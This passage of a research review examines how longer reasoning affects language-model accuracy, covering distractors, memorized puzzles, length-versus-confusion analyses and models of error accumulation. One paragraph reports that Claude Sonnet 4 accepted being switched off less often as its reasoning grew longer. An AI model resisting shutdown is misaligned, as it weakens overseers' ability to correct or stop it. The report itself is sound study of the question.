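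Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 again became less accurate with larger reasoning budgets. Their responses typically named the famous paradox that the question resembled, then applied the mathematics for that paradox. In the controlled setup, adding distractors to these questions tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3. If distraction were the only problem, more distractors should have lowered accuracy. Gema and colleagues argue that the extra text hides the resemblance to the famous puzzle, so the model reads the question it was actually given. The results fit this explanation, but OpenAI doesn't release o3's reasoning, so outsiders can't check whether o3 recognized the paradoxes.

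Models make the same mistake without long reasoning. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. According to the paper, nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered without extended reasoning. They got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered versions. The 100 human participants did better on the altered versions, getting 80.5% right, compared with 50.5% of the originals.

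On the altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. The models seem to make these errors largely because they memorized the original riddles. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

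Models also do worse on altered versions of well-known logic puzzles. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) pairs 97 well-known puzzles with versions whose answers are obvious, and every model in the study did much better on the original puzzles than on the easy versions. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that eleven models solved nearly all of 25 classic puzzles but often gave the memorized solution to altered versions where it no longer worked.

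A memorized solution can therefore be the model's first guess. With further reasoning, the model may reread the question and correct that guess, or it may explain away the wording that conflicts with it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an example of the second, using an altered version of Fibonacci's rabbit problem. In the original, a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the number of pairs runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without long reasoning correctly answered that the population never changes. The reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and gave the usual Fibonacci growth. This is a single case, but the falling accuracy of Opus 4 and R1 on the paradox questions also suggests that when a model mistakes a question for a familiar one,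 longer reasoning does not reliably correct the mistake and can entrench it.

### From study hours to sleep and stress

In the counting and paradox questions, the prompt contains everything needed for a certain answer. Gema and colleagues' third task requires a judgment instead. It uses a public data set of students, with the hours per day that each one spent on study, sleep, social life, physical activity and extracurricular activities, plus stress level and gender. The model has to predict the student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10. The score for 500 students is the root mean square error, in which a lower value is better:

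> RMSE = √( sum of (predicted grade − actual grade)² ÷ number of students )

Study hours are the best predictor of grades in these data, with a correlation of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be no straight-line relationship). With thinking off, Opus 4's predictions already depended somewhat too much on sleep and stress. As the thinking budget rose, they depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and the errors grew.

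One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4, spent 9.0 on physical activity and had a grade of 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with 16,384. In both reasoning traces, the model described nine hours of physical activity as extreme and predicted that exhaustion would lower the grade. But the student's five time entries add up to exactly 24 hours, as do those in every other record printed in the paper, so "physical activity" is probably whatever time the other activities left over. The model calculated the total in both traces and wrote that it made sense, but still treated the nine hours as exercise.

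Poor sleep and stress are plausible reasons for a low grade, but without graded examples, a model could not work out how much each factor mattered in this data set. Longer reasoning could only replace one assumption with another, and Opus 4's first assumption happened to be better. With a requested budget, Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini and R1 also got worse, Qwen3-32B got better, and the remaining four models showed no clear trend.

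R1's result deserves little weight. R1 sometimes gave the student's identification number instead of a grade, and Gema and colleagues capped the resulting errors at 1,000. A single such answer could shift R1's average by more than the 0.05 they count as a trend.

Adding worked examples to the prompt, in the form of 8 or 16 other students with their grades, largely fixed the problem. Every model made smaller errors, Opus 4's predictions followed study hours at all reasoning budgets, and predictions no longer got worse with longer reasoning for any model except o3-mini. The traces show that the model used the examples by looking for the most similar student and starting from that student's grade. In one case it found a near match with a grade of 8.98, which was also the true grade of the student it was assessing. It predicted 8.7 without reasoning and 8.9 with the largest budget, so longer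 reasoning gave the better prediction in this case.

This remedy depends on suitable examples. Gema and colleagues also made an artificial version of the data in which students who studied more had higher grades overall but lower grades within each group. The RMSE was 0.2 to 0.25 when the examples and the test student came from the same group, and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from different groups. Traces of 100 and 20,000 tokens did equally well, so longer reasoning neither caused nor fixed this error.

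### Logic grids and second-guessing

Logic grids should favor long reasoning because the solver has to combine many clues. The researchers used 200 "zebra puzzles", which describe a row of five to eight people, each with a different hobby, sport, drink and so on, and ask for one detail. The largest grids have 64 cells, so at roughly 100 tokens per cell, a solver that never backtracked would need about 6,400 tokens, well within the 16,000-token reasoning limit. Real traces do backtrack, so some of the longest could still have reached the limit.

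In the natural setup, all nine models were less accurate in their longer answers. But in the controlled setup, the paper's summary table lists the three Claude models and o3-mini as improving with larger budgets and the other five as noisy. The paper's detailed account differs from the table in places. Opus 4 improved, declined and then recovered, and the main text describes a pronounced decline for R1 that the table records as noise.

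Gema and colleagues compared the shortest and longest traces for the same puzzle. The shortest tended to work through the clues in order, while the longest tested many arrangements and repeatedly questioned deductions that were already sound. In one puzzle, the task was to find which of eight people supports the Tennessee Titans. The squash player stands immediately to the left of the person who likes fishing, who stands immediately to the left of the Titans supporter. Other clues establish that person 6 likes dancing and that person 7 plays tennis and supports another team.

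The solution depends on keeping hobbies and sports apart. Person 6 can still be the squash player because dancing is a hobby, and person 7 can still like fishing because tennis is a sport, which puts the Titans supporter in position 8. In the shortest trace, of 6,205 tokens, the model first failed to place the three people, then realized that person 6 had a hobby but no sport yet, and solved the puzzle. In the longest trace, of 21,774 tokens, the model at one point considered the correct arrangement and gave the correct reasons for it. But in its visible answer, it rejected that arrangement because person 6 already had dancing and person 7 already had tennis, and it answered 5.

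The model met the same obstacle in both traces, and the short one was short because the model got past it. Gema and colleagues suggest that a stated budget may discourage aimless exploration, which would explain why the controlled setup produced no general decline. The decline in the natural setup could equally be due to the puzzles on which a model got stuck.

### How general the declines were

The table uses the paper's summary of trends to count how many of the nine models did worse, better or neither as reasoning grew longer. "Neither" includes flat and noisy results and models that were already near a perfect score. Gema and colleagues recorded a trend only if the confidence intervals did not overlap and either accuracy changed by more than 2 percentage points or RMSE changed by more than 0.05.

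| Task | Controlled: worse | Controlled: better | Controlled: neither | Natural: worse | Natural: better | Natural: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, numerical distractors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting, code distractors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Grades, no examples | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Grades, with examples | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Logic grids | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
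| Total | 11 | 11 | 23 | 21 | 0 | 24 |

Even on tasks selected to reveal inverse scaling, requesting more reasoning improved results as often as it worsened them, and about half of all the combinations showed no clear trend. Six of the 11 declines in the controlled setup came from the three Claude models on the two counting tasks. In the natural setup, no model did better in its longer answers on any task. The difference between the two setups is a reason to be careful with any result based on ranking answers by length.

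Established benchmarks showed even less harm. Gema and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on three sets of school arithmetic problems (MultiArith, ASDiv and GSM8K) and on GSM-IC, and accuracy barely changed with the reasoning budget. But the models wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on these problems, so the experiment did not test very long traces. The same three models also took nine tests from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a collection of tasks on which larger language models had done worse than smaller ones. Most results were flat or improved with more reasoning, so the causes of failure in larger models on those tasks are apparently different from the causes of failure in longer traces.

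The researchers also gave the models 15 sets of questions about safety-related attitudes. On one set, which asks whether the model would mind being switched off, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. But o3's share rose from 72% to 76%, and R1's stayed at about 71–72%. Most results on the other sets were flat or noisy.

### Distractors in documents and search results

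Models that search the web or read a company's files constantly receive text that is irrelevant to the task. Lee and colleagues tested whether this text has a similar effect to the distractors in artificial questions, such as how many fruits an apple and an orange make. They took 11 existing benchmarks and gave seven reasoning models each question in four forms: on its own, after random documents, after an unrelated chat history, and after a "hard negative", a passage that resembles the question in subject and style but doesn't help to answer it. Some hard negatives came from the original benchmarks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest. A filter removed passages that changed or revealed the answer.

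Hard negatives lowered most models' scores the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87.3 to 37.4 on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents, and from 74.8 to 25.2 on the retail part of TauBench, where the model acts as a customer-service agent. Its score on AIME mathematics problems fell only from 87.7 to 83.2.

Lee and colleagues' headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is misleading because they average the 11 scores with a harmonic mean, which very low scores dominate. The 80% drop was in an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose score on the retail task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The losses are still large with an ordinary average, which falls by 45% for that model, from 48.5 to 26.8, and by 29% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

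Lee and colleagues tested how distractors change the effect of longer reasoning by repeating the natural setup on four benchmarks, ranking five answers to each question by length. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on MuSiQue and the retail task. They were less accurate on BBQ, a test of social bias, and on BBEH-Mini, which draws on the same collection of hard reasoning problems as Gema and colleagues' logic grids. When the prompt included hard negatives as distractors, longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks.

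This is the most worrying result for everyday use, because people expect reasoning to help most with tasks that require a model to combine documents or use tools. It has the same limitation as the other evidence from ranked answers, but the reversal still shows that a long trace is a different sign in the two conditions. On these two tasks, long traces tend to accompany useful work when the prompt is clean and confusion when it is noisy.

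In a second analysis, Lee and colleagues sorted the distractors into five groups by how closely they resembled the question. As the resemblance increased, accuracy fell and the models used more reasoning tokens. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, so the amount of text does not explain the extra reasoning. The models apparently used the extra tokens to work out whether a plausible passage was relevant, as Opus 4 did with the percentages in the counting task.

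Training can reduce the harm from distractors. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on noisy prompts. Its average score with hard negatives rose from 24.6 to 31.5 when the reward depended mainly on the final answer, and to 33.4 when they added a reward for identifying the useful information in the prompt. Simply instructing the model to find the relevant material hardly helped (25.0).

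Results are more mixed when models are compared with reasoning switched on and off. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, asked models to translate, edit or otherwise process texts that each contained three stray instructions, such as a leftover note reading "Output as JSON". A response passed only if the model did the task properly and ignored all three. Switching reasoning on lowered the pass rate in Qwen3 models of conventional design, which have up to about 32 billion parameters, but raised it in the three Qwen models with a mixture-of-experts design, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

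Su and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the effect of the mixture-of-experts design from that of size, because they had no conventional models as large as the biggest mixture-of-experts ones. Total size alone is an unlikely explanation, though, because under the same kind of distraction, reasoning helped the smallest mixture-of-experts model, which has 30 billion parameters, but hurt the conventional model from the same family with 32 billion.

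## Does length itself cause the errors?

Long reasoning traces are often wrong, but this may be because models write more on problems they were already likely to get wrong. That explanation can't account for experiments that force models to keep reasoning, where accuracy also eventually falls. But these experiments lengthen traces unnaturally, and researchers have not settled why the extra reasoning does harm.

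### Confusion as a common cause

An invented example shows how the pattern can mislead. Suppose a model answers every question five times, as in the natural setup of Gema and colleagues, and one attempt in five goes off track at random. On track, the model writes about 2,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. Off track, it writes about 6,000 tokens and is right 30% of the time. In this example, going off track makes the model both write more and err more often, and length itself has no effect on accuracy.

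The longest of the five attempts is a confused one on 67% of questions (1 − 0.8⁵), so the longest answers are right only about 50% of the time, while the shortest are right 90% of the time. Length caused none of this 40-point drop, which is as large as the steepest one Gema and colleagues found in DeepSeek-R1.

The objection is strongest against plots that pool answers to different questions. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to MATH-500 into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and fell to 44.4% in the longest. Either hard problems or confusion could produce this fall. The same plot was nearly flat for the models the paper calls "native-thinking", so a long trace is not a warning sign in every model.

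Ranking several answers to the same question by length removes the effect of difficulty but not of confusion, which can affect one attempt and not another.

The objection does not apply to assigned budgets. The researchers choose the budget before the model starts, so confusion cannot influence which attempts get a large one. Confusion can still influence how long an attempt runs within its budget, but Gema and colleagues averaged all the answers given at each budget rather than plotting each answer against its own length. Their controlled results therefore show that requesting more reasoning made the Claude models worse at counting. However, the request may do harm by some means other than length. For instance, asking for 16,384 tokens might suggest to the model that an easy question is hard.

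The survey by Hu and colleagues groups together studies that rank answers by length and studies that assign reasoning budgets. But ranking answers by length shows which ones to distrust, while assigning budgets shows what happens when someone asks a model to reason longer.

### Repeated attempts at the same question

In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) generated ten answers to each of 7,473 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 7,500 competition problems from MATH. They used two models with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and ranked each question's answers by length.

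In three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose and then fell as answers got longer. The distilled model did best with its fourth-shortest answers on GSM8K and its second-shortest on MATH. DeepScaleR did best with its second-shortest answers on GSM8K and its shortest on MATH. The shortest answer was right on more than 60% of questions in every combination.

Su, Healey and colleagues suggest that reasoning beyond a certain length spoils answers that would otherwise be correct. Their evidence is that on about 10% of questions, the distilled model's second-longest answer was right and its longest was wrong. But the longest answer is a separate attempt, not a continuation of the second-longest. A model that got 90% of its attempts right at every length would show the same pattern on 9% of questions by chance.

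Another problem is that each answer was limited to 8,000 tokens. On MATH, the two models' wrong answers averaged 6,106 and 6,521 tokens, compared with 2,460 and 2,907 for right ones. With averages so close to the limit, many of the wrong answers were probably cut off before they were finished, a possibility the paper acknowledges.

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* by leaving out unfinished traces. They drew 20 answers to each question from four larger models, then compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. The table shows average accuracy on three 30-problem mathematics competitions.

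| Model | Shortest (%) | Random (%) | Longest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

For the last three models, choosing the shortest trace instead of a random one raised accuracy by only 2 to 5 points, while choosing the longest lowered it by 12 to 19. Occasional confusion would produce this pattern. If the model in the invented example went off track in 5% of its attempts, the shortest of 20 attempts would be right 90% of the time, a random one 87% and the longest 52%. The results are what we would expect if length did no harm, but they don't rule out some harm.

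The number of words such as "wait", "however" and "hmm" in a trace is a rough measure of confusion. Wrong traces contained far more of them than right ones. In mathematics, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 352 in wrong traces and 95 in right ones. Longer traces have more room for such words, so Hassid and colleagues also compared traces of similar length. The wrong ones still contained more in almost every case, so right and wrong attempts differ in something other than length.

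Hard questions still needed more reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used an average of 4,900 tokens for right answers to the easiest third of the mathematics problems and 14,400 for right answers to the hardest third. Hassid and colleagues conclude that shorter reasoning is better within a single question, easy or hard, but their figures for the hardest third of GPQA Diamond don't support this. Right answers there were slightly longer than wrong ones in three models and equally long in the fourth.

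Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pattern extends to more models, using ten of them, in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*. They drew 16 traces for each of 300 mathematics problems and 198 science questions, and subtracted each question's average length and accuracy before looking for a correlation. Shorter traces were more accurate in most models on both sets. The link was most consistent on hard mathematics problems, but on easier ones some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces.

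*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) likewise found that length mattered mainly on questions a model could solve only some of the time. On those questions, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct answers. The method partly creates this peak because it measures how far each trace's length is from the average for correct traces. Correct traces therefore cluster around zero, while wrong ones can lie anywhere.

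Even if length is only a symptom, it is useful for choosing between answers. Hassid and colleagues start several traces at once, stop them all when the first three finish, and take a majority vote among those three. This beat an ordinary majority vote at every amount of compute they tested and took up to 33% less time. But choosing a trace that happened to be short is different from shortening one that would have been long, so this doesn't show that a model would improve if it wrote less.

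### Training models on shorter traces

Training can change how much a model writes. Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each on 1,000 traces from QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B had produced ten traces per question, and one copy was trained on the shortest, one on the longest and one on a random choice. Average accuracy on the mathematics competitions was 57.9% after training on short traces, 56.3% after random ones and 56.0% after long ones.

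This is weak evidence that length does harm. The gain of 1.6 points over random traces equals about one and a half problems out of 90, and the new model's traces were only 5.8% shorter. Short traces also tend to be right more often, so the model may have learned from better examples.

Su, Healey and colleagues trained their models to prefer the shorter of two answers, whether or not it was right. Answers became 30% to 60% shorter, and accuracy fluctuated but did not fall much. Much of the reduction came from wrong answers, but right ones also became 10% to 25% shorter. If length had been causing many of the errors, accuracy should have clearly improved, so the result fits verbose overthinking better than harmful overthinking.

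### Forcing a model to continue

The most direct test is to extend a trace after the model has tried to finish it. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Thinking More always Help?* by inserting "Wait" several times. They tested three distilled R1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, and report that accuracy rose and then fell in every case. The table gives figures for the smallest model, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets.

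| Benchmark | Usual reasoning | Some extra reasoning | Much more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.2% (385) | 87.3% (1,100) | 70.3% (15,980) |
| MATH-500 | 83.2% (2,657) | about 84.7% (4,983) | 78.3% (16,109) |

The extra reasoning caused the errors. Confusion cannot explain these falls, because the software extended every trace, including those the model had finished without difficulty. In one example, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The model gave the expected answer, a profit of $70,000, with its usual reasoning and again at 5,000 tokens, but at 12,000 tokens it answered −$10,000.

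The experiment is weaker evidence about traces that become long naturally. On GSM8K, the longest traces were about 41 times their usual length. The word "Wait" may also prompt revisions by itself. Comparing it with a neutral phrase at the same number of tokens would separate the effect of the word from the effect of length.

A second version of the experiment held every trace to an exact number of tokens, and accuracy again fell as the number rose. Some of these errors occurred because the model was cut off mid-reasoning. When simplifying √242, the model found the right answer, 11√2, within 256 tokens. With 2,048 tokens, it was still rechecking the factors when its reasoning was cut off after "242 = 2 *", and it gave 2 as its final answer.

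Ghosal and colleagues recommend using the tokens for several independent traces and taking a vote. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K question, enough for about 41 traces of the usual length, voting raised the smallest model's accuracy to about 92%, while a single trace extended to that length scored about 70%. This is strong evidence for voting over extending one trace with repeated "Waits" when answers are easy to compare, but it doesn't show that voting beats a model that decides when a question needs longer reasoning.

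### The variance model

Ghosal and colleagues argue that when accuracy rises and then falls with longer reasoning, even the early gain is an illusion. In their account, extra reasoning only makes the answers more varied, without bringing the typical answer closer to the truth. At first, this variety helps the model hit the right answer by chance.

Suppose the right answer is 13, and the model's answers follow a bell curve centered on 10 and are rounded to the nearest whole number. The table shows how often the model answers 13 as the standard deviation σ grows. The last column shows the same for a model whose answers are centered on 13.

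| σ | Centered on 10 (%) | Centered on 13 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 38.3 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 19.7 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

When the answers center on a wrong number, some spread helps because they begin to reach 13, the correct answer. With too much spread, they scatter over so many other numbers that few land on 13. If the answers already center on 13, any added spread lowers accuracy.

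The general version replaces right and wrong with a reward that is itself a bell curve, centered on the right answer with standard deviation σᵣ. The expected reward R is the reward for each possible answer, multiplied by the probability of that answer and added up. For two bell curves, this sum depends only on the distance D between their centers and on their combined variance S:

> R = [1 ÷ √(2πS)] × exp(−D² ÷ 2S), where S = σᵣ² + σ²

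The first factor shrinks as S grows, because the answers become more thinly spread. The second grows, because a given distance matters less when the curves are wide. To find the best balance, take the logarithm and set its slope to zero:

> ln R = −½ ln(2πS) − D² ÷ 2S
>
> slope = −1 ÷ 2S + D² ÷ 2S² = 0, so S = D²

The best variance for the answers is therefore σ² = D² − σᵣ². With D = 3 and σᵣ = 1, this gives σ = √8, or about 2.8, which is close to the peak in the table. If D is smaller than σᵣ, the best variance is zero.

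The voting result casts doubt on this explanation of the early gain. In voting on GSM8K, the smallest model's most common answer was correct for about 92% of questions. Under the variance model, its answers to those questions were already centered on the correct answer, so more spread could only lower accuracy. Spread could help on the other 8%, but if the center is off by at least 1, the chance of a correct answer is at most about 24%. Spread could therefore have added at most about 2 points, but accuracy rose by 5.1. At least part of the gain probably came from the model correcting real mistakes.

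As further evidence, Ghosal and colleagues measured entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers become more varied. On MATH-500, the smallest model's entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12 with some extra reasoning and to 3.0 with much more. The last figure is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 78.3%. Even measured in bits, an average of 3.0 would require the wrong answers to be spread over more than 1,000 different values per question. The researchers may have counted differences in wording as differences in the answer. The answers still plausibly became more varied, but the size of the increase is doubtful.

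### The error-accumulation model

In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy first rises with longer reasoning because dividing a problem into more steps makes each step easier, not because of luck. Accuracy then falls because every step adds another chance of error.

Their model describes a sum with T additions, which the language model solves in N equal steps. At each step, it must first pick out the right part of the problem to work on, and it fails with probability T/C, where C is the greatest difficulty its training prepared it for. It must then do the arithmetic, and it fails with probability T/(NM), where M measures how much it can handle in one step. If a single failure ruins the answer, the accuracy is:

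> A(N) = α × [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(NM))]ᴺ

Here α is a constant that does not depend on N. For example, if α = 1, T = 12, M = 20 and C = 1,200, the chance of picking the wrong part is 1% at every step, and the chance of an arithmetic mistake is 0.6/N.

| Steps | Arithmetic error per step (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 39.6 |
| 2 | 30 | 48.0 |
| 3 | 20 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 12 | 50.2 |
| 12 | 5 | 47.9 |

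Five steps are best, though the peak is shallow. The exact formula for the best number of steps is:

> N* = (T/M) × Z/(Z + 1), where Z is the solution below −1 of Z × eᶻ = −(1 − T/C)/e

Here Z is about −1.15 and N* about 4.6, and the best whole number of steps is 5. Doubling the number of additions, T, to 24 raises the best number to 7. If T stays at 12 but M doubles to 40, the best number falls to 2. The best number is therefore higher for harder problems and lower for stronger models. Extra steps eventually become harmful because of the 1% risk of picking the wrong part, and would always help without it.

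Wu and colleagues tested these predictions by training small GPT-2 models to add in steps whose size the researchers could set. Because the researchers controlled the length of the reasoning, the model's confusion could not have made it longer. On sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. This is clear evidence that length can cause errors, at least in a small model doing a simple task with no chance to check its work.

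The simple formula doesn't match these figures well. If all steps in a trace were equally reliable, the error per step would rise from about 0.8% with 5 steps to 1.0% with 12 and 1.6% with 24. The formula predicts that it should fall, because each step in a longer trace has less to do. However, Wu and colleagues extend their proof to more general kinds of error, including steps with different error rates.

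They also tested ordinary instruction-tuned models. On 30 hard MATH problems, the most accurate length was 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter one. They drew 60 solutions per problem and picked the best length after seeing the results. Because there were few solutions at each length, some of the best length's apparent advantage must be luck.

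*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes that later steps in a trace are less reliable because the model has more trouble attending to its own earlier results. Its formula for the error rate at step d is ε₀ + γd/L, where ε₀ is the starting rate and γ/L is the increase per step. With the paper's values for GPT-4o, the error rate rises from about 2% to about 5% by step 30. This gives an accuracy of 78% after 10 steps and 34% after 30, the same as GPT-4o's results on puzzles that require 10 and 30 moves.

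These puzzles don't show what happens when a model reasons longer about the same problem, since a 30-move puzzle is harder than a 10-move one. Guo and colleagues also limit their claim to tasks where the model must track an exact state and one slip ruins the result. They recommend giving the model a program to do the tracking in such tasks.

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives a single best reasoning length from another theory, which treats reasoning as a tree of choices. The prediction held in a two-layer model trained on an artificial task, but the paper acknowledges that its results do not definitively prove that large language models have a single best length.

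### Telling the explanations apart

The two models describe different kinds of extra length. In Wu and colleagues' model, every step is necessary, and a longer trace splits the same work into smaller steps. The word "Wait" usually adds reasoning after the work is finished. Errors can still accumulate because each review can turn a right answer into a wrong one, but a review can also correct a mistake.

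The formula leaves out such repairs, although Zhou, Rong and Lin's model usually recovered from an inserted wrong answer when it could keep reasoning. But even with repairs included, constant chances of repair and damage would not explain why accuracy rises and then falls. Suppose each "Wait" repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. Accuracy then moves steadily toward 80% from wherever it starts. For accuracy to rise and then fall, repairs must become less likely or damage more likely as the trace grows.

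Zhou, Ling and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets were best for harder problems, which fits both models. In the error-accumulation model, a harder problem has more work to divide. In the variance model, the typical answer to a harder problem may lie further from the right one, so the best spread would be larger.

Voting at each length would be a better test. Researchers could draw many traces per question with no "Wait", one "Wait", two and so on, and record the most common answer each time. If extra reasoning only spreads the answers around the same center, the most common answer should not improve, even while single-trace accuracy is rising. It should improve if the extra reasoning helps the model solve the problem.

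Researchers could check the reasoning steps in the part of the curve where accuracy falls. If errors accumulate, a wrong answer should follow from a particular false step, and long traces without one should still end correctly. Under the variance model, final answers can vary even when every step is sound. Researchers could test for this by sampling many final answers from sound traces of different lengths.

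Neither model allows for a mistake that a reasoning model has already rejected but that still affects what it writes next. Feng and colleagues found evidence that this happens by dividing traces into steps and marking those that belonged to abandoned attempts. In all ten reasoning models, the share of abandoned steps predicted errors more consistently than length did. Choosing the trace with the smallest share from a set of 64 raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME by up to 10%, while choosing by length helped less.

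They then took traces that had ended in wrong answers, removed the abandoned attempts, and let the model continue, which substantially raised its accuracy. Editing also shortens a trace, so this result doesn't fully separate content from length. But together with the stronger correlation, it suggests that Feng and colleagues are right to look at what the extra tokens contain, because a failed attempt can keep affecting the reasoning after the model has abandoned it.

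## Why models keep reasoning: first guesses, self-doubt and training rewards

A guess can apparently prolong a model's reasoning even if the model never wrote it down. Researchers have also traced long reasoning to self-doubt and to training rewards that don't encourage stopping. Their experiments are good evidence that models waste tokens, but only a few show lost accuracy, and the extra length may not have caused that loss.

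### Measuring a first guess

When DeepSeek-R1 counted the letter r in "strawberry", it soon found three, but then wrote "But I thought strawberry has two Rs". It recounted several times, once writing as if it were looking the word up in a dictionary, before it answered 3. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a model forms a first guess as soon as it reads a question, and that it keeps re-checking when its reasoning conflicts with that guess.

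To measure the guess, they made models skip their reasoning. The software filled the reasoning section with a sentence such as "I will answer directly" and closed it, so the model had to answer at once. Four such sentences, with 16 samples each, gave 64 guesses per question. If g₁ to g₆₄ are the guesses and a is the answer the model gives after reasoning, the distance between them is:

> D = (|g₁ − a| + |g₂ − a| + … + |g₆₄ − a|) ÷ 64

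If 40 of 64 guesses are 2, the other 24 are 3, and the final answer is 3, D is 40 ÷ 64, or about 0.6. For multiple-choice questions, D is the share of guesses that differ from the final answer.

Dang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 on letter counting in Chinese and English, logic questions, and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They split each set of questions into low-D and high-D halves. In all 15 combinations of model and test, traces were 15% to 43% longer in the high-D half.

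Difficulty could explain this, because a hard question can produce both a bad guess and a long trace. Dang and colleagues reply that, within a task, models needed about as many tokens to reach their first answer whether D was high or low, so the extra tokens came afterwards. This reply is reasonable for letter counting and, with some exceptions, for the logic questions, but the AIME results are much weaker. Each half contained only 15 problems, and AIME answers range from 0 to 999. On one problem with the answer 211, R1's guesses were all between 15 and 25. If its guesses are usually that small, D mostly measures how large the answer is.

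### Removing the question

Dang and colleagues then ran two causal tests on the 14-billion-parameter model. In the first, they deleted the question from the prompt once the model had reached an answer, and let it continue from its reasoning. If looking back at the question brings back the first guess, deleting the question should reduce re-checking.

| Questions | Accuracy with question (%) | Accuracy without (%) | Tokens with question | Tokens without |
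|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting, English | 93.8 | 93.2 | 541 | 453 |
| Letter counting, Chinese | 73.4 | 72.9 | 1,082 | 783 |
| Logic | 27.2 | 29.3 | 6,321 | 5,858 |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 10,796 | 7,706 |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7 | 46.7 | 13,429 | 10,303 |

On the 2024 AIME, the model reached its first answer after an average of 5,023 tokens. It then wrote another 5,773 tokens with the question in place and 2,683 without it, a reduction of 54%. On the other tests, the reduction was 31% to 36%.

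Most of the tokens saved were therefore waste. Accuracy rose by one problem on AIME 2024 and three on AIME 2025, and Dang and colleagues attribute these gains largely to traces that had been repeating the same text without finishing. Such repetition is a different failure from giving up a right answer.

The test may also have missed harmful overthinking. The paper's rule places the first answer at the earliest passage that contains the model's *final* answer. If the researchers used that rule here, and a model reached the correct answer 6 before settling on 5, they would have deleted the question only after 5 appeared, when the model had already made the error.

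Deleting the question also removes information the model needs to check its answer properly, so the model would probably re-check less even if it had never made a guess.

### Planting a false guess

The second test changes the model's guess without changing the question. Dang and colleagues took the 500 Chinese letter-counting questions with the lowest D and the 500 with the highest. For each question, they trained the model on 50 rewordings of a statement such as "There are 3 letters 'r' in the word 'strawberry'", then asked it about that word. They also trained it on statements about other words to measure the effect of the training itself.

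| First guess before training | Statements used in training | Tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to final answer | False, about other words | 356 | 89.5 |
| Close to final answer | False, about the word in question | 455 | 83.4 |
| Far from final answer | True, about other words | 601 | 67.0 |
| Far from final answer | True, about the word in question | 412 | 76.6 |

A false statement about the word made traces 28% longer and lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, while a true one made them 31% shorter and raised accuracy by 9.6 points. This is the best evidence that a first guess can cause extra reasoning, because each pair of rows uses the same questions. The false statements also raised the standard deviation of trace length from 147 to 478 tokens, so a minority of very long traces probably accounts for much of the increase in length.

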